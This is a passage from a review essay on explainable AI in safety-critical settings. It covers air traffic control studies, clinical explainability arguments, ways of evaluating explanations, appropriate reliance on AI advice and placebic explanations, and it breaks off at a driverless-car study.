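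The view is most convincing where operators can check the advice itself. At high altitude, controllers typically keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If the software proposes turning one aircraft 20 degrees to the left, the controller can picture the new path on the radar screen and see whether it stays clear of other traffic. Whether the turn is safe doesn't depend on how the software found it. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch et al., 2023) reviewed 48 articles and likewise found that developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end users need information about its results or behaviour.

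### What reading costs

An explanation takes time to read even when the advice is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that one advisory in 1,000 is wrong, that an explanation takes 10 seconds to read, and that reading it raises the controller's chance of catching wrong advice by 20 percentage points. Catching one extra error then takes

1 / (0.001 × 0.2) = 5,000 explanations

or almost 14 hours of reading, during which the controller is not watching the other aircraft. Those 5,000 advisories contain about five errors. Engineers who made the system ten times more reliable would remove four or five of them, whereas the explanations help the controller catch one.

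The case against explaining is much stronger for routine advice than for advice that contradicts the controller's own plan. If the software explains only those disagreements, and one in 20 of the advisories involved is wrong, catching one extra error takes 100 explanations, or about 17 minutes.

The argument depends on the 20-point figure, and the true value could even be negative. *To explain or not to explain?*, a discussion of clinical decision software, cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

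### Validation in place of explanation

A doctor cannot check a risk score the way a controller checks a turn, because the score predicts something that has not happened yet. The argument for omitting explanations in hospitals is that doctors can't rely on them either. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. For example, a heat map over a chest X-ray may mark the correct part of a lung without showing whether the network reacted to signs of pneumonia or to a medical tube in the same place. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably take the map as confirmation.

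HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a related argument by Babic and colleagues that explanations produce "ersatz understanding", in which people wrongly believe they understand the black box better. Newer methods have not removed the problem. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still describes added explanations as unstable, only partly faithful to the model and insufficiently validated in clinics.

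Ghassemi and colleagues would use validation instead of explanation. Developers would test the model thoroughly on patients from their own hospital and from others, and doctors would rely on it because it had performed well. Medicine already works this way in part. *"Just" accuracy?* recounts London's argument that doctors often cannot say how or why a treatment works, and that evidence of accuracy matters most.

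*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) replies that explanations are the main tool against loss of control, a danger that validation alone cannot prevent. Validation measures how often a model was right for a study's patients. If the hospital later changes its laboratory equipment, the model may no longer be as accurate, and a doctor who sees only the score has no way to notice. An explanation might reveal the change, for instance if lactate suddenly dominated every score. But software that checks whether inputs still fall within the validated range could detect it sooner, without asking a busy doctor to interpret an explanation.

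In reply to the a complaint that explanations simplify, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* records the argument that the ideal gas law also simplifies reality and still explains a great deal. But engineers know roughly when the gas law fails, and a doctor looking at one heat map has no comparable knowledge. The fairness objection is harder to answer. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that patients are owed explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources, and a patient refused an intensive-care bed may need the reasons immediately to contest them.

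According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk, Ghassemi still thinks explanations can and should be used to audit and monitor systems and to catch flaws and biases. On this view, an explanation method that is unsuitable for deciding about one patient may still be useful to the people who maintain the model.

### Bare advice against explained advice

Air traffic control has supplied the most direct evidence, largely through three projects in SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management. One of them, ARTIMATION, compared bare advice with two kinds of explained advice. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students at the end of their training. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate solutions and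 mostly keeps the best, worked out how to resolve each conflict. Participants saw its solution in one of three displays:

| Display | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Black box | The proposed flight paths, the instructions in order, and the smallest distance between the aircraft |
| Heat map | The same, plus green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would meet another |
| Storyboard | The solution step by step, sometimes a less efficient alternative, and the latest safe moment to act |

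In each scenario, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then studied the display for 30 to 60 seconds. They drew the solution they would use themselves and filled in a questionnaire.

All 11 experts said in the debriefing that they preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. In their questionnaires, they also found it significantly more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.021) or the storyboard (p = 0.002). The students' questionnaires showed no significant difference in acceptability, though six of the ten students preferred the black box. Some participants warned that the heat map could cover important information on the radar. Hurter and colleagues concluded that designers should not give explanations during time-pressured tasks, but should use them in training, in tool development and after operations.

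Experts favoured the black box, but an index of attraction or aversion, calculated from electrical brain activity on the two sides of the forehead, was higher for the storyboard. The difference was not significant (p = 0.088), so it is weak evidence, but Hurter and colleagues suggest that experts may have favoured the black box partly because it resembled their usual tools.

TAPAS, another of the projects, ran two three-day simulations with Spanish operational staff. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues, 2022) describes a conflict tool that listed the aircraft involved, the time to the conflict, the expected separation and a ranked set of instructions. The designers left out any separate explanation of the AI's reasoning. Controllers considered the information sufficient, and most doubted that more would have helped in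 the short time available. When the highly automated version malfunctioned, they noticed every time and took over. Valle and colleagues caution that well-trained controllers would be expected to do so, and participants worried that years of only monitoring would erode the skills needed to notice malfunctions and take over.

The other TAPAS simulation covered traffic planning a day ahead, where staff had time to read. The tool explained its decisions with decision trees, which staff found appropriate but sometimes obscure, and too detailed for daily work. They said they already trusted CASA, an algorithm that assigns delays to flights across Europe, because it solves the problem, even though it is a black box to them. Valle and colleagues concluded that users need trust in a system more than they need explanations from it.

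After the planning trial, the SESAR Joint Undertaking wrote that the results helped to confirm explainability as a key element in developing trust. Its closing slides for the project, *Explainability and Trust*, reconcile this with the finding that operators need few explanations at work: they build trust beforehand, partly through explanations during training and certification.

### Matching the controller's style

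MAHALO, the third project, tested whether controllers respond more to advice in their own style or to advice that shows its basis. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they received advice that followed their own style, the group's average style or an optimised solution that ignored their preferences. The advice appeared as a line showing the new heading, either alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with both the diagram and a text explanation that included the intended separation. Every controller saw all nine combinations of advice type and display format in two traffic scenarios.

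In three of the four combinations of country and scenario, the style of the advice significantly affected how much controllers agreed with it. The amount of detail had no significant main effect on anything Westin and colleagues measured, including agreement, understanding, workload and response time.

This result supports leaving out explanations less than it first appears to. If explanations slowed controllers down, response times should have risen with the amount of detail, but they did not rise significantly. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In one Italian scenario, more detail raised agreement with advice in the group's style but lowered it for personal and optimised advice (p = 0.011). Westin and colleagues also grouped the controllers in that scenario by whether they usually kept aircraft about as far apart as the optimised advice intended. With the full text, those who did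 typically left the planned separation unchanged, while those who did not changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles.

Westin and colleagues therefore argue that transparency is meant to help people judge whether advice suits the situation, so more of it should not be expected to produce more agreement. An explanation that leads a controller to change unsuitable advice has served its purpose. Repeating just two scenarios may also have weakened any effect of transparency, since controllers could become familiar with a conflict however little the display showed them.

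The effect of style was uneven. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with advice meant to match their own style, while in one Swedish scenario the reverse was true. The personal models were based on only six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time.

### What controllers want explanations for

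All three projects began with displays designed by researchers. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) instead asked eight licensed controllers from four countries when they would want an explanation at all. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI detects a conflict and proposes turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. They then considered 11 goals, and the paper gives usable counts for nine of them.

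| Goal | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 of 8 |
| Informing a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 |
| Understanding why similar conflicts got different advice | 6 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the AI | 4 |
| Improving the advice | 4 |
| Balancing several objectives | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1, and 2 more on request |
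| Acting on advice they agree with | 0, and 1 on request |

For the remaining two goals, ensuring safety and detecting bias, Fennedy and colleagues describe a strong need without giving a number in the text.

The controllers' demand for explanations was highest for reports, which fits the proposal to explain afterwards. But when they ranked the goals by importance, safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5, and reports and informing supervisors came last, at 9.25 and 9.5. The group was small and the differences in ranking were not statistically significant, but demand for an explanation seems to be a poor guide to its value for safety. Controllers may want help with reports because paperwork is tedious, and two of them noted that "AI could write it in a way that protects me".

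The even split over disagreements matters more for live work. One controller saw no need for an explanation after rejecting the advice. Another said that an explanation could completely change a decision, particularly if the AI had noticed something the controller had missed. For live operations, Fennedy and colleagues favour explanations on request rather than none, such as a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant aircraft, because not every live situation is urgent.

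### Did controllers reject explanation, or these explanations?

Opponents of this view can reply that the controllers were right to reject ARTIMATION's heat map and storyboard because these were badly chosen explanations. Both took longer to read than the black box and seem not to have explained much. When asked whether they understood why the algorithm had generated its solution, participants gave all three displays an average of 3.44 out of 5 in hard scenarios. The published averages for this question are all multiples of one-ninth, so they probably come from an earlier round with nine controllers, which Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022) reported in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*. In the larger sample, experts rated their understanding at 4.0 for the black box, 3.5 for the heat map and 3.2 for the storyboard, but these differences were not significant.

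A separate part of ARTIMATION supports this reply, because time pressure was not the difficulty there. Researchers compared explanations of predicted take-off delays from SHAP, LIME and DALEX, a software package that also divides a prediction into contributions from its inputs. Red bars marked inputs that increased the predicted delay, and green bars marked inputs that reduced it. Nine people took part in this offline test, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Fennedy and colleagues report that controllers preferred DALEX but criticised all three methods for highlighting inputs that lacked operational relevance. Presenting those inputs more clearly would do little to help a controller manage traffic.

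Even the black box showed the smallest distance between the aircraft, which lets a controller check that the solution works. TAPAS users also wanted to see the effects of a proposed solution before deciding. Controllers in both projects seem to have wanted to know what the advice would do more than how it was produced. During a disagreement, a well-chosen explanation might state one effect, such as "Your turn brings it within 4 miles of a third aircraft."

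The studies also did not test whether explanations help people catch wrong advice, which is what matters most for safety. ARTIMATION assessed task performance by questionnaire, and its participants handled one conflict at a time with at least 30 seconds to study the display, so they faced little of the time pressure that its recommendation concerns. MAHALO measured behaviour but varied the style of the advice, not its safety. TAPAS included malfunctions but did not compare runs with and without explanations. A recent editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, recommends a design that none of these studies used. It keeps the AI's predictions the same, compares people with and without explanations, and records errors detected, time and workload. Experiments with drivers and clinicians have come closer to this design.

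The MAHALO and ARTIMATION teams later wrote joint advice in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023). They recommend transparency for tasks without time pressure, and more of it when the controller and the system disagree. The two recommendations conflict when a disagreement arises a minute before two aircraft meet. For such cases, they suggest that showing the intended separation would be enough. Otherwise, they would let controllers choose what to see and when, which is close to the layered displays that supporters of fixed formats propose.

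### Explaining before and after

Keeping explanations out of urgent work makes training and review more important. ARTIMATION's participants thought the more explanatory displays had the most potential in training, where trainees could see how the algorithm works before using a simpler display on duty. Two controllers warned against starting too early, because trainees might copy the AI's strategy before developing their own. After a shift, controllers could replay the radar recording and stop it at the moment of the advice. Controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study wanted pictures and the surrounding traffic at this stage, because an instruction to turn left means little without them.

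Reviewers can also use explanations that would be too unreliable for a single decision. Suppose heat maps are misleading in one case out of five. A remote operator deciding about one stopped car cannot know whether its map is one of the misleading ones. An auditor with 100 hard stops can still notice that most of the maps highlight flat, human-shaped outlines, and ask engineers to test the network on cardboard figures. This works only if the errors vary from case to case. A black baseline, for example, would hide dark clothing in all 100 maps. The auditor should therefore repeat the analysis with other baselines, which an operator would not have time to do.

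In the braking car, this arrangement suits the passenger, who can wait for the reason until the car is stationary. The operator may need the reason sooner. A live picture is enough when the cause is a cardboard figure, but if the car has stopped for something the camera does not show, such as a brake fault, the picture will show a clear road. The operator then needs to know the cause before releasing the car, so an explanation in next week's audit would come too late.

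## How to measure whether an explanation fits its context

Researchers can test whether an operator makes better decisions after reading why a car stopped, and the four views of explanation predict different results. If fixed formats are good enough, operators should do as well with them as with adapted ones. If explanations only get in the way, operators should do best without them. But an explanation can score well on one measure and badly on another, so which view appears right can depend on the measure researchers choose.

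### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides tests of explanations into three levels, and much later work uses the same division.

| Level | Participants | Task | Example with the braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users | The real task, or part of it | Remote operators in a simulated control room decide whether stopped cars may drive on |
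| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers look at a heat map and predict whether the network reported a person |
| Functionally grounded | None | A computed score | Software greys out the highlighted pixels and records how far the network's confidence falls |

Testing explanations with real users on real tasks gives the most direct evidence of fit, because the test includes the recipient's job, knowledge and time limit. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the software's explanations with ones that people write for each other, which would show how much the software's explanations could still improve. Tests with real users are expensive, and a result for operators may not hold for passengers. Recruiting experts is also not enough if they work without realistic time pressure, as they did in the ARTIMATION study.

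Simplified tasks let researchers change one part of the context and keep the rest constant. For example, they could test how short a message must be by showing volunteers the same explanation for two, five or twenty seconds and asking each time what the network had reported. Doshi-Velez and Kim list three typical tasks: choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an explanation, and working out what would have to change for the output to change. Operators do none of these at work. Correctly predicting that the network will report a person shows that a volunteer has understood the network, but an operator has to judge whether the network is right. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, cite evidence that success at predicting outputs is a poor predictor of success in real tasks.

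Another weakness of asking people to choose the better explanation is that they may prefer one that matches their expectations, whatever the model actually used. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people picked the best heat maps for photographs of animals. Some of the maps they chose highlighted the body parts they expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a zebra's stripes.

Computed metrics are easy to run and repeatable, and they are the usual way to check faithfulness. They cannot measure fit directly, because they are calculated from the model, the input and the explanation, without any information about the recipient. A heat map gets the same score whether a passenger has one second to look at it or an investigator has a month. Some computed scores can stand in for measurements of people, as word count can for reading time, but only after somebody has shown that the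 two correlate for the people concerned. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider these metrics most appropriate once studies with people have validated them. They also ask researchers to match their claims to their tests. For example, a computed score can support the claim that a heat map is faithful, but not that it helps operators.

AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) suggests narrowing the candidates with tests that need fewer resources, then testing the rest with real users. The first tests could eliminate the wrong candidates. A faithfulness test would probably reject the outlined camera image because it reveals almost nothing about how the network works, even though it may be the most useful thing an operator could see.

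### Choosing criteria by purpose

Liao and colleagues propose choosing the criteria for a test by its usage context, the purpose for which someone seeks an explanation. They distinguish six:

- Model improvement: finding and correcting a model's faults.
- Capability assessment: learning what a system can and cannot do.
- Decision support: deciding what to do about a case.
- Adapting control: working out how to adjust the system's behaviour.
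- Domain learning: learning about a subject from patterns the AI has found.
- Model auditing: checking that a model meets standards such as fairness, security and privacy.

Thirty-five XAI experts and 32 online workers with investing experience rated how important 12 criteria were for each purpose, on a scale from 1 to 5. The online workers did not rate the criteria for model improvement. The following are some of the criteria, with the average rating from both groups.

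| Criterion | Decision support | Model auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Communicating the AI's uncertainty | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Compactness | 3.09 | 2.84 |

Purpose changed which criteria the experts considered important, but the type of application, from medical diagnosis to lending, made no significant difference. The two groups disagreed about personalisation, which the online workers rated 4.09 for adjusting a system and the experts rated 2.94. These results give some support to adaptation, although the ratings measure what people think they want, which may differ from what would help them.

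Liao and colleagues suggest turning the ratings into weights. Researchers would score an explanation method on each criterion, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. Suppose the outlined camera image scores 0.2 for completeness and 0.9 for comprehensibility, while a 40-page technical report scores 0.9 and 0.3. With the ratings above as weights, and only these two criteria, the totals are:

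| Purpose | Camera image | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 3.34 × 0.2 + 4.07 × 0.9 = 4.33 | 3.34 × 0.9 + 4.07 × 0.3 = 4.23 |
| Model auditing | 4.28 × 0.2 + 3.60 × 0.9 = 4.10 | 4.28 × 0.9 + 3.60 × 0.3 = 4.93 |

The ranking changes with the purpose, as it should. But for decision support, the 40-page report scores within 0.1 of the image, even though nobody can read it in the operator's 20 seconds. The scores are this close because a weighted sum lets completeness compensate for a report being too long to read in time. In safety-critical work, every explanation should have to meet the time limit before scores are compared.

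Purpose is also only one part of the explanation context, and it leaves out how much time the recipient has. Compactness probably received a low rating because none of the five applications in the survey normally requires a decision within seconds. The Alicante controllers, by contrast, asked for brief explanations in heavy traffic.

### From criteria to an experiment

*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly) reports on Dagstuhl Seminar 25142, where 20 researchers met in 2025 to design reusable experiments. The participants thought the list of 12 criteria focused too much on explanations and too little on the people using them. It left out reliance, situation awareness, mental load and how well a person and an AI perform together. They then worked out which measures matter for several purposes.

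| Purpose | Main measures | Less relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | How much better the model becomes after experts correct it; whether explanations are faithful, stable and useful for choosing a correction | End users' satisfaction |
| Auditing and capability assessment | Whether the auditor really understands the system; faithfulness; stability; how many cases the explanations cover | Joint performance and reliance |
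| Decision support | Whether people decide correctly; appropriate reliance | Understanding of the model, which is optional |

In one of their cases, a nurse has to choose which of several patients gets the only free bed in intensive care. The nurse first chooses alone, then sees an AI system's ranking of the patients by urgency, and then makes a final choice. One group of nurses sees only the ranking. Another also sees counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have put patient B above patient A. A third sees feature attributions, which show why A ranked above B. The AI is right in 80% of the decisions, and the researchers report results separately for when it is right and when it is wrong.

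The nurse's first choice shows whether the AI changed the nurse's mind. If the nurse had already chosen the right patient, agreeing with a correct ranking is not evidence of reliance. But committing to an answer first also makes the nurse think about the patients before seeing any advice, which may not happen on a busy ward. The design also has no deadline. Because every nurse in a group gets the same kind of explanation, it could show that explanations help nurses, but not that fitting them to each nurse helps more.

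### Many metrics, few situations

Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith presented preliminary results from a review of 160 publications that together proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations, some of them synonymous and others overlapping. Speith argued that researchers should state what they want people to understand, because understanding an explanation, understanding an output and understanding a model are different things. For example, a nurse may correctly read a bar chart that explains a risk score without knowing whether the score is plausible for the patient.

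Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected computed metrics from 362 publications and combined them into 41 groups. They also sorted the groups into five levels of "contextuality":

| Level | What the metric uses or changes | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| I | Only the explanation and the input | 13 |
| II | The model's outputs or internal activity as well | 13 |
| III | Altered inputs | 7 |
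| IV | An altered or retrained model | 6 |
| V | Special data or models for which the right explanation is known | 2 |

Despite its name, this scale doesn't take the recipient into account. Greying out parts of a camera image is level III because it alters the input, regardless of who will read the heat map. A metric can reach level V even if nobody has considered who needs the explanation or how much time they have. Eighteen of the 41 groups directly measure faithfulness, so researchers have many ways to check whether an explanation is true to the model. Dembinsky and colleagues add that few metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good.

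Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, try to make the metrics easier to compare. From eleven surveys they identify five recurring problems. Researchers introduce metrics without stating which property each one measures, leave out the conditions under which a result holds, seldom check how sensitive a metric is, ignore disagreements between metrics, and often provide no software. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a standard card to accompany each new metric. The card's four parts cover what the metric measures and at which of the three levels, where it applies and what it assumes, how well it has held up in tests, and how it relates to other metrics.

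Their worked example is the deletion test, which removes the pixels that a heat map ranks highest and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. The card describes how a method could cheat by highlighting pixels whose removal makes the picture look unnatural, so that the network loses confidence because the picture is strange rather than because its evidence is gone. The test can also fail an accurate map. If the cardboard figure's outline and face both suggest a person, removing the outline may hardly affect the network's confidence, even though the network used it.

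The card has entries for the type of model and data and for whether the explanation is local or global, but none for the recipient's task, time or workload. Designers of safety-critical systems could add one, which would at least make it obvious when a metric has never been tried under the conditions where people will use the explanation.

Studies with people are also unevenly spread. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) found 82 studies that tested explanations from working AI models on suitable participants. They classified the studies by Liao and colleagues' six purposes, and some studies had more than one purpose.

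| Purpose | Studies |
|---|---|
| Decision support | 50 |
| Capability assessment | 24 |
| Domain learning | 9 |
| Model improvement | 3 |
| Model auditing | 1 |
| Adapting control | 0 |

Hospital staff adjust their systems, but none of the 82 studies tested an explanation for that purpose. A nurse tired of false alarms, for example, may want to raise the alarm threshold for one patient and needs to know what the system would then miss. Only one study looked at auditing, so those who want to move explanations out of urgent work and into audits have almost no evidence from healthcare that explanations help auditors.

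The studies had 34.5 participants on average, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Most participants took part because of their medical training, and only eight studies included people with personal experience of the condition or subject concerned.

### Situation awareness and workload

For an operator or controller, the most important effect of an explanation may be on their awareness of the rest of the situation. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The situation awareness global assessment technique, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed for pilots, is a standard way to measure it. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks the participant questions about the situation. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's records.

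Stumpf and colleagues describe how Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah extended the idea to explanations. People working with an AI need to know what it did, why it did it, and what it will do next or would do in another situation. In the control room, the experimenter could therefore ask about both the road and the AI:

| Level | The road | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which cars are standing still? | What did car 12 report? |
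| Understanding | Which of them is blocking the ambulance? | Why did it report a person there? |
| Anticipation | Which junction will jam next? | Will the next car stop at the same shop? |

Answers about the road and answers about the AI need separate scores. Suppose operators correctly answer 80% of the road questions and 40% of the AI questions without an explanation, and 65% and 75% with one. The average rises from 60% to 70%, but the operators know less about the road, perhaps because they were reading about car 12 when the ambulance arrived.

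The questions must also cover what the operator needs to know. Stumpf and colleagues recommend identifying this through goal-directed task analysis, in which researchers break a job down into goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision depends on. Even well-chosen questions test memory, and an operator who glances at a screen when necessary may remember little and still work safely. A variant of the technique leaves the screens on and times the answers, so that people who know where to look also score well. Neither version suits real traffic, where researchers can't pause the cars and the questions would distract the operator.

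Researchers most often measure workload with a questionnaire. The best known, NASA's Task Load Index, asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. People usually fill it in after a task, so it can miss a message that overloaded them for five seconds. A second task, such as pressing a button whenever a small light comes on, can reveal such moments, because slower presses suggest that the main task leaves less attention to spare. Researchers can also record heart rate or pupil size, although stress and lighting also affect these.

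A low reported workload is not always a good sign, because an operator who has stopped checking the AI's advice will also report an easy shift. If an adaptive system shortens its messages whenever a camera detects signs of strain, researchers should not use the same camera to judge whether the shorter messages helped, because an error in its estimate of strain would affect both the messages and the evaluation.

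### Appropriate reliance

Stumpf and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with questionnaires, while reliance is behaviour that they can observe. One measure is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a person drops their own answer for the AI's. For numbers, researchers use the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

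If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees that the AI puts it at 60%, and settles on 50%, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. Relying on the AI this much is sensible if it is right but dangerous if it is wrong, so researchers also need to know which advice was correct before either measure can show *appropriate* reliance.

Suppose that an AI gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them, and that anyone who overrides wrong advice then makes the right decision.

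| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 70 | 78 |
| Rejected right advice | 10 | 2 |
| Overrode wrong advice | 12 | 6 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 84 |
| Total cost | 8 × 10 + 10 × 1 = 90 | 14 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 142 |

The explanations prevent eight needless rejections but add six accepted errors, so researchers who measured only accuracy would find a small improvement. The explanations do more harm than good if accepting an error is more than about 1.3 times (8/6) as bad as rejecting good advice. Releasing a car towards a pedestrian is far worse than holding a safe car for another minute. If accepting an error counts as 10 and rejecting good advice counts as 1, the explanations increase the total harm by more than half.

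The explanations mainly made people agree more. They followed 97.5% of right advice instead of 87.5%, and 70% of wrong advice instead of 40%. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell right from wrong advice from a general readiness to say yes. They measure the ability as

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Here d′ is 1.40 without explanations and 1.44 with them. On this measure, people became hardly any better at recognising errors, and almost all of the change came from their greater readiness to agree.

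The result also depends on how reliable the AI is. If people kept following right and wrong advice at the same rates, the explanations would start to reduce total harm once the AI was wrong in fewer than about 3 cases in 100, because there would be little wrong advice for people to accept. The same explanation could therefore suit a mature system but be dangerous in an early version. In practice, the rates would probably change too, since people tend to check a reliable system less, so a test on one version of the AI is weak evidence about the next.

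### Explanations that satisfy without informing

Much of the evidence for particular designs comes from ratings. People rated their trust in the ConEX film recommender, their understanding of ContextualSHAP's texts and the acceptability of ARTIMATION's displays. If ratings reflect how much an explanation helps, they are a quick and cheap way to measure fit.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but add nothing. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the age at which someone should start drawing a Social Security pension, a task few of them knew well. A person who starts later gets more each month but for fewer years, and marriage complicates the choice.

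Participants had up to seven and a half minutes to practise on ten invented cases, and saw the best answer after each. One group of 63 got no explanation. A second group got placebic explanations, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. A third got "actionable" explanations, for example that this person will live long and should therefore file later to raise the monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

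| Group | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.52 years |

The actionable explanations led to significantly smaller errors than the placebic ones (p = 0.0025). Yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of how much the explanations had helped did not differ significantly (p = 0.091). Across all three groups, people who made smaller errors tended to be more satisfied with the practice session (r = −0.39) but hardly more satisfied with the assistant (r = −0.07).

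The advantage over no explanation is less clear, because the actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses than the group without explanations, but the difference in average error was not significant (p = 0.073). Placebic explanations did not satisfy people more than no explanation, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to. The study shows that measuring satisfaction can fail to distinguish useful explanations from empty ones, but not that any explanation will satisfy people.

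An earlier experiment with chess puzzles gave a similar result. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had an assistant recommend moves during practice. It gave some players placebic explanations (that a move was the most advantageous) and others actionable ones that named the tactic, such as a pawn attacking the king and a rook at once. Players then solved new puzzles alone. Their scores, which rewarded speed and few mistakes, averaged 0.129 after actionable explanations, 0.102 after placebic ones and 0.110 after no explanation. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

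During practice, however, the group given placebic (empty) explanations had the highest average score, 0.130, and that score fell by a fifth once the assistant was gone. Testing these players only with the assistant's help would have made the empty explanations seem to work. When an operator must sometimes take over from a failed system, performance without the AI's help is worth measuring separately.

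Both experiments used lay people who were learning a task, and the researchers wrote the explanations instead of taking them from an explanation method. Shymanski and colleagues cite some evidence that experts judge explanations better. But even experts can only rate what they notice. A controller can usefully report that a display was slow to read, but not an error that the display caused them to miss.

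### What a sound test needs

To find out whether fitting an explanation to its context helps, researchers need at least three groups: one with the fitted explanation, one with a generic explanation and one with the AI's advice alone. Suppose operators decide correctly in 82% of cases with advice alone, 88% with a generic explanation and 89% with a fitted one. Without the generic group, researchers would attribute the whole seven-point gain to the fitting, although it adds only one point. Without the advice-only group, they could not tell whether either explanation was better than no explanation. AIhub also recommends comparing explanations with relevant alternatives that are not explanations, which in the control room might be a better camera or a clearer alarm.

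A study needs to compare adapted explanations with the best fixed format the designers could produce, because that is the comparison that matters to a hospital or an airport. An adapted message will easily beat a raw chart of 40 inputs. A stricter test would add a group of operators who receive messages adapted for someone else. If they did as well as operators who received messages adapted for them, the benefit would come from the variety or wording of the messages rather than their fit.

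The test also needs enough cases in which the AI is wrong. To detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of wrong advice that nurses override, researchers need about 390 decisions on wrong advice in each group, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). If each nurse makes 20 decisions and the AI is wrong in four, each group needs almost 100 nurses, and more if each nurse's decisions resemble one another. Detecting a fall from 60% to 30%, as in the invented example, would take only about 11 nurses per group. Most of the healthcare studies were therefore large enough, at best, to detect a severely harmful explanation, but not a moderately harmful one.

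Researchers can't solve this by making the AI wrong half the time, because test subjects would soon stop trusting it and check everything, which people do not do with a system that fails once in 1,000 cases. The Dagstuhl participants chose 80% accuracy for the nurses partly for this reason. That is still far below what a certified system would need, so people in such a test are probably more alert than they would be at work. Long sessions with rare errors would be more realistic but cost much more.

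Finally, people need to work under the time pressure they would face on the job. A real operator also has other cars to watch, so a deadline alone does not reproduce that pressure. In a test of the control room, each group should have the same 20 seconds, the same queue and the same chance of an emergency elsewhere, and the clock should keep running while the operator reads.

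## Whether fitted explanations improve decisions in cars and hospitals

Experiments in cars and hospitals have measured comfort, understanding, reliance, task performance and safety, but only some gave people a decision to make. Researchers can count the errors of drivers who may have to take over from the car and doctors who may have to reject a wrong diagnosis. A passenger in a driverless car makes no driving decisions, so the passenger's satisfaction when the car gives no explanation is not evidence of better decisions.

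### Comfort and the timing of messages

Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When 2Talk*, tested whether a driverless car should announce every event as it happens or select which events to announce and when. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 sat in the front passenger seat of a simulated car, wearing a headset that showed them the road and their own phone. In one set of rides, a recorded voice announced each event as it began. In the other, the voice followed a selective policy, announcing an event at once, after 20 seconds or not at all, depending on how much the event mattered and what the passenger was doing. Whenever both policies produced a message, the wording was the same.

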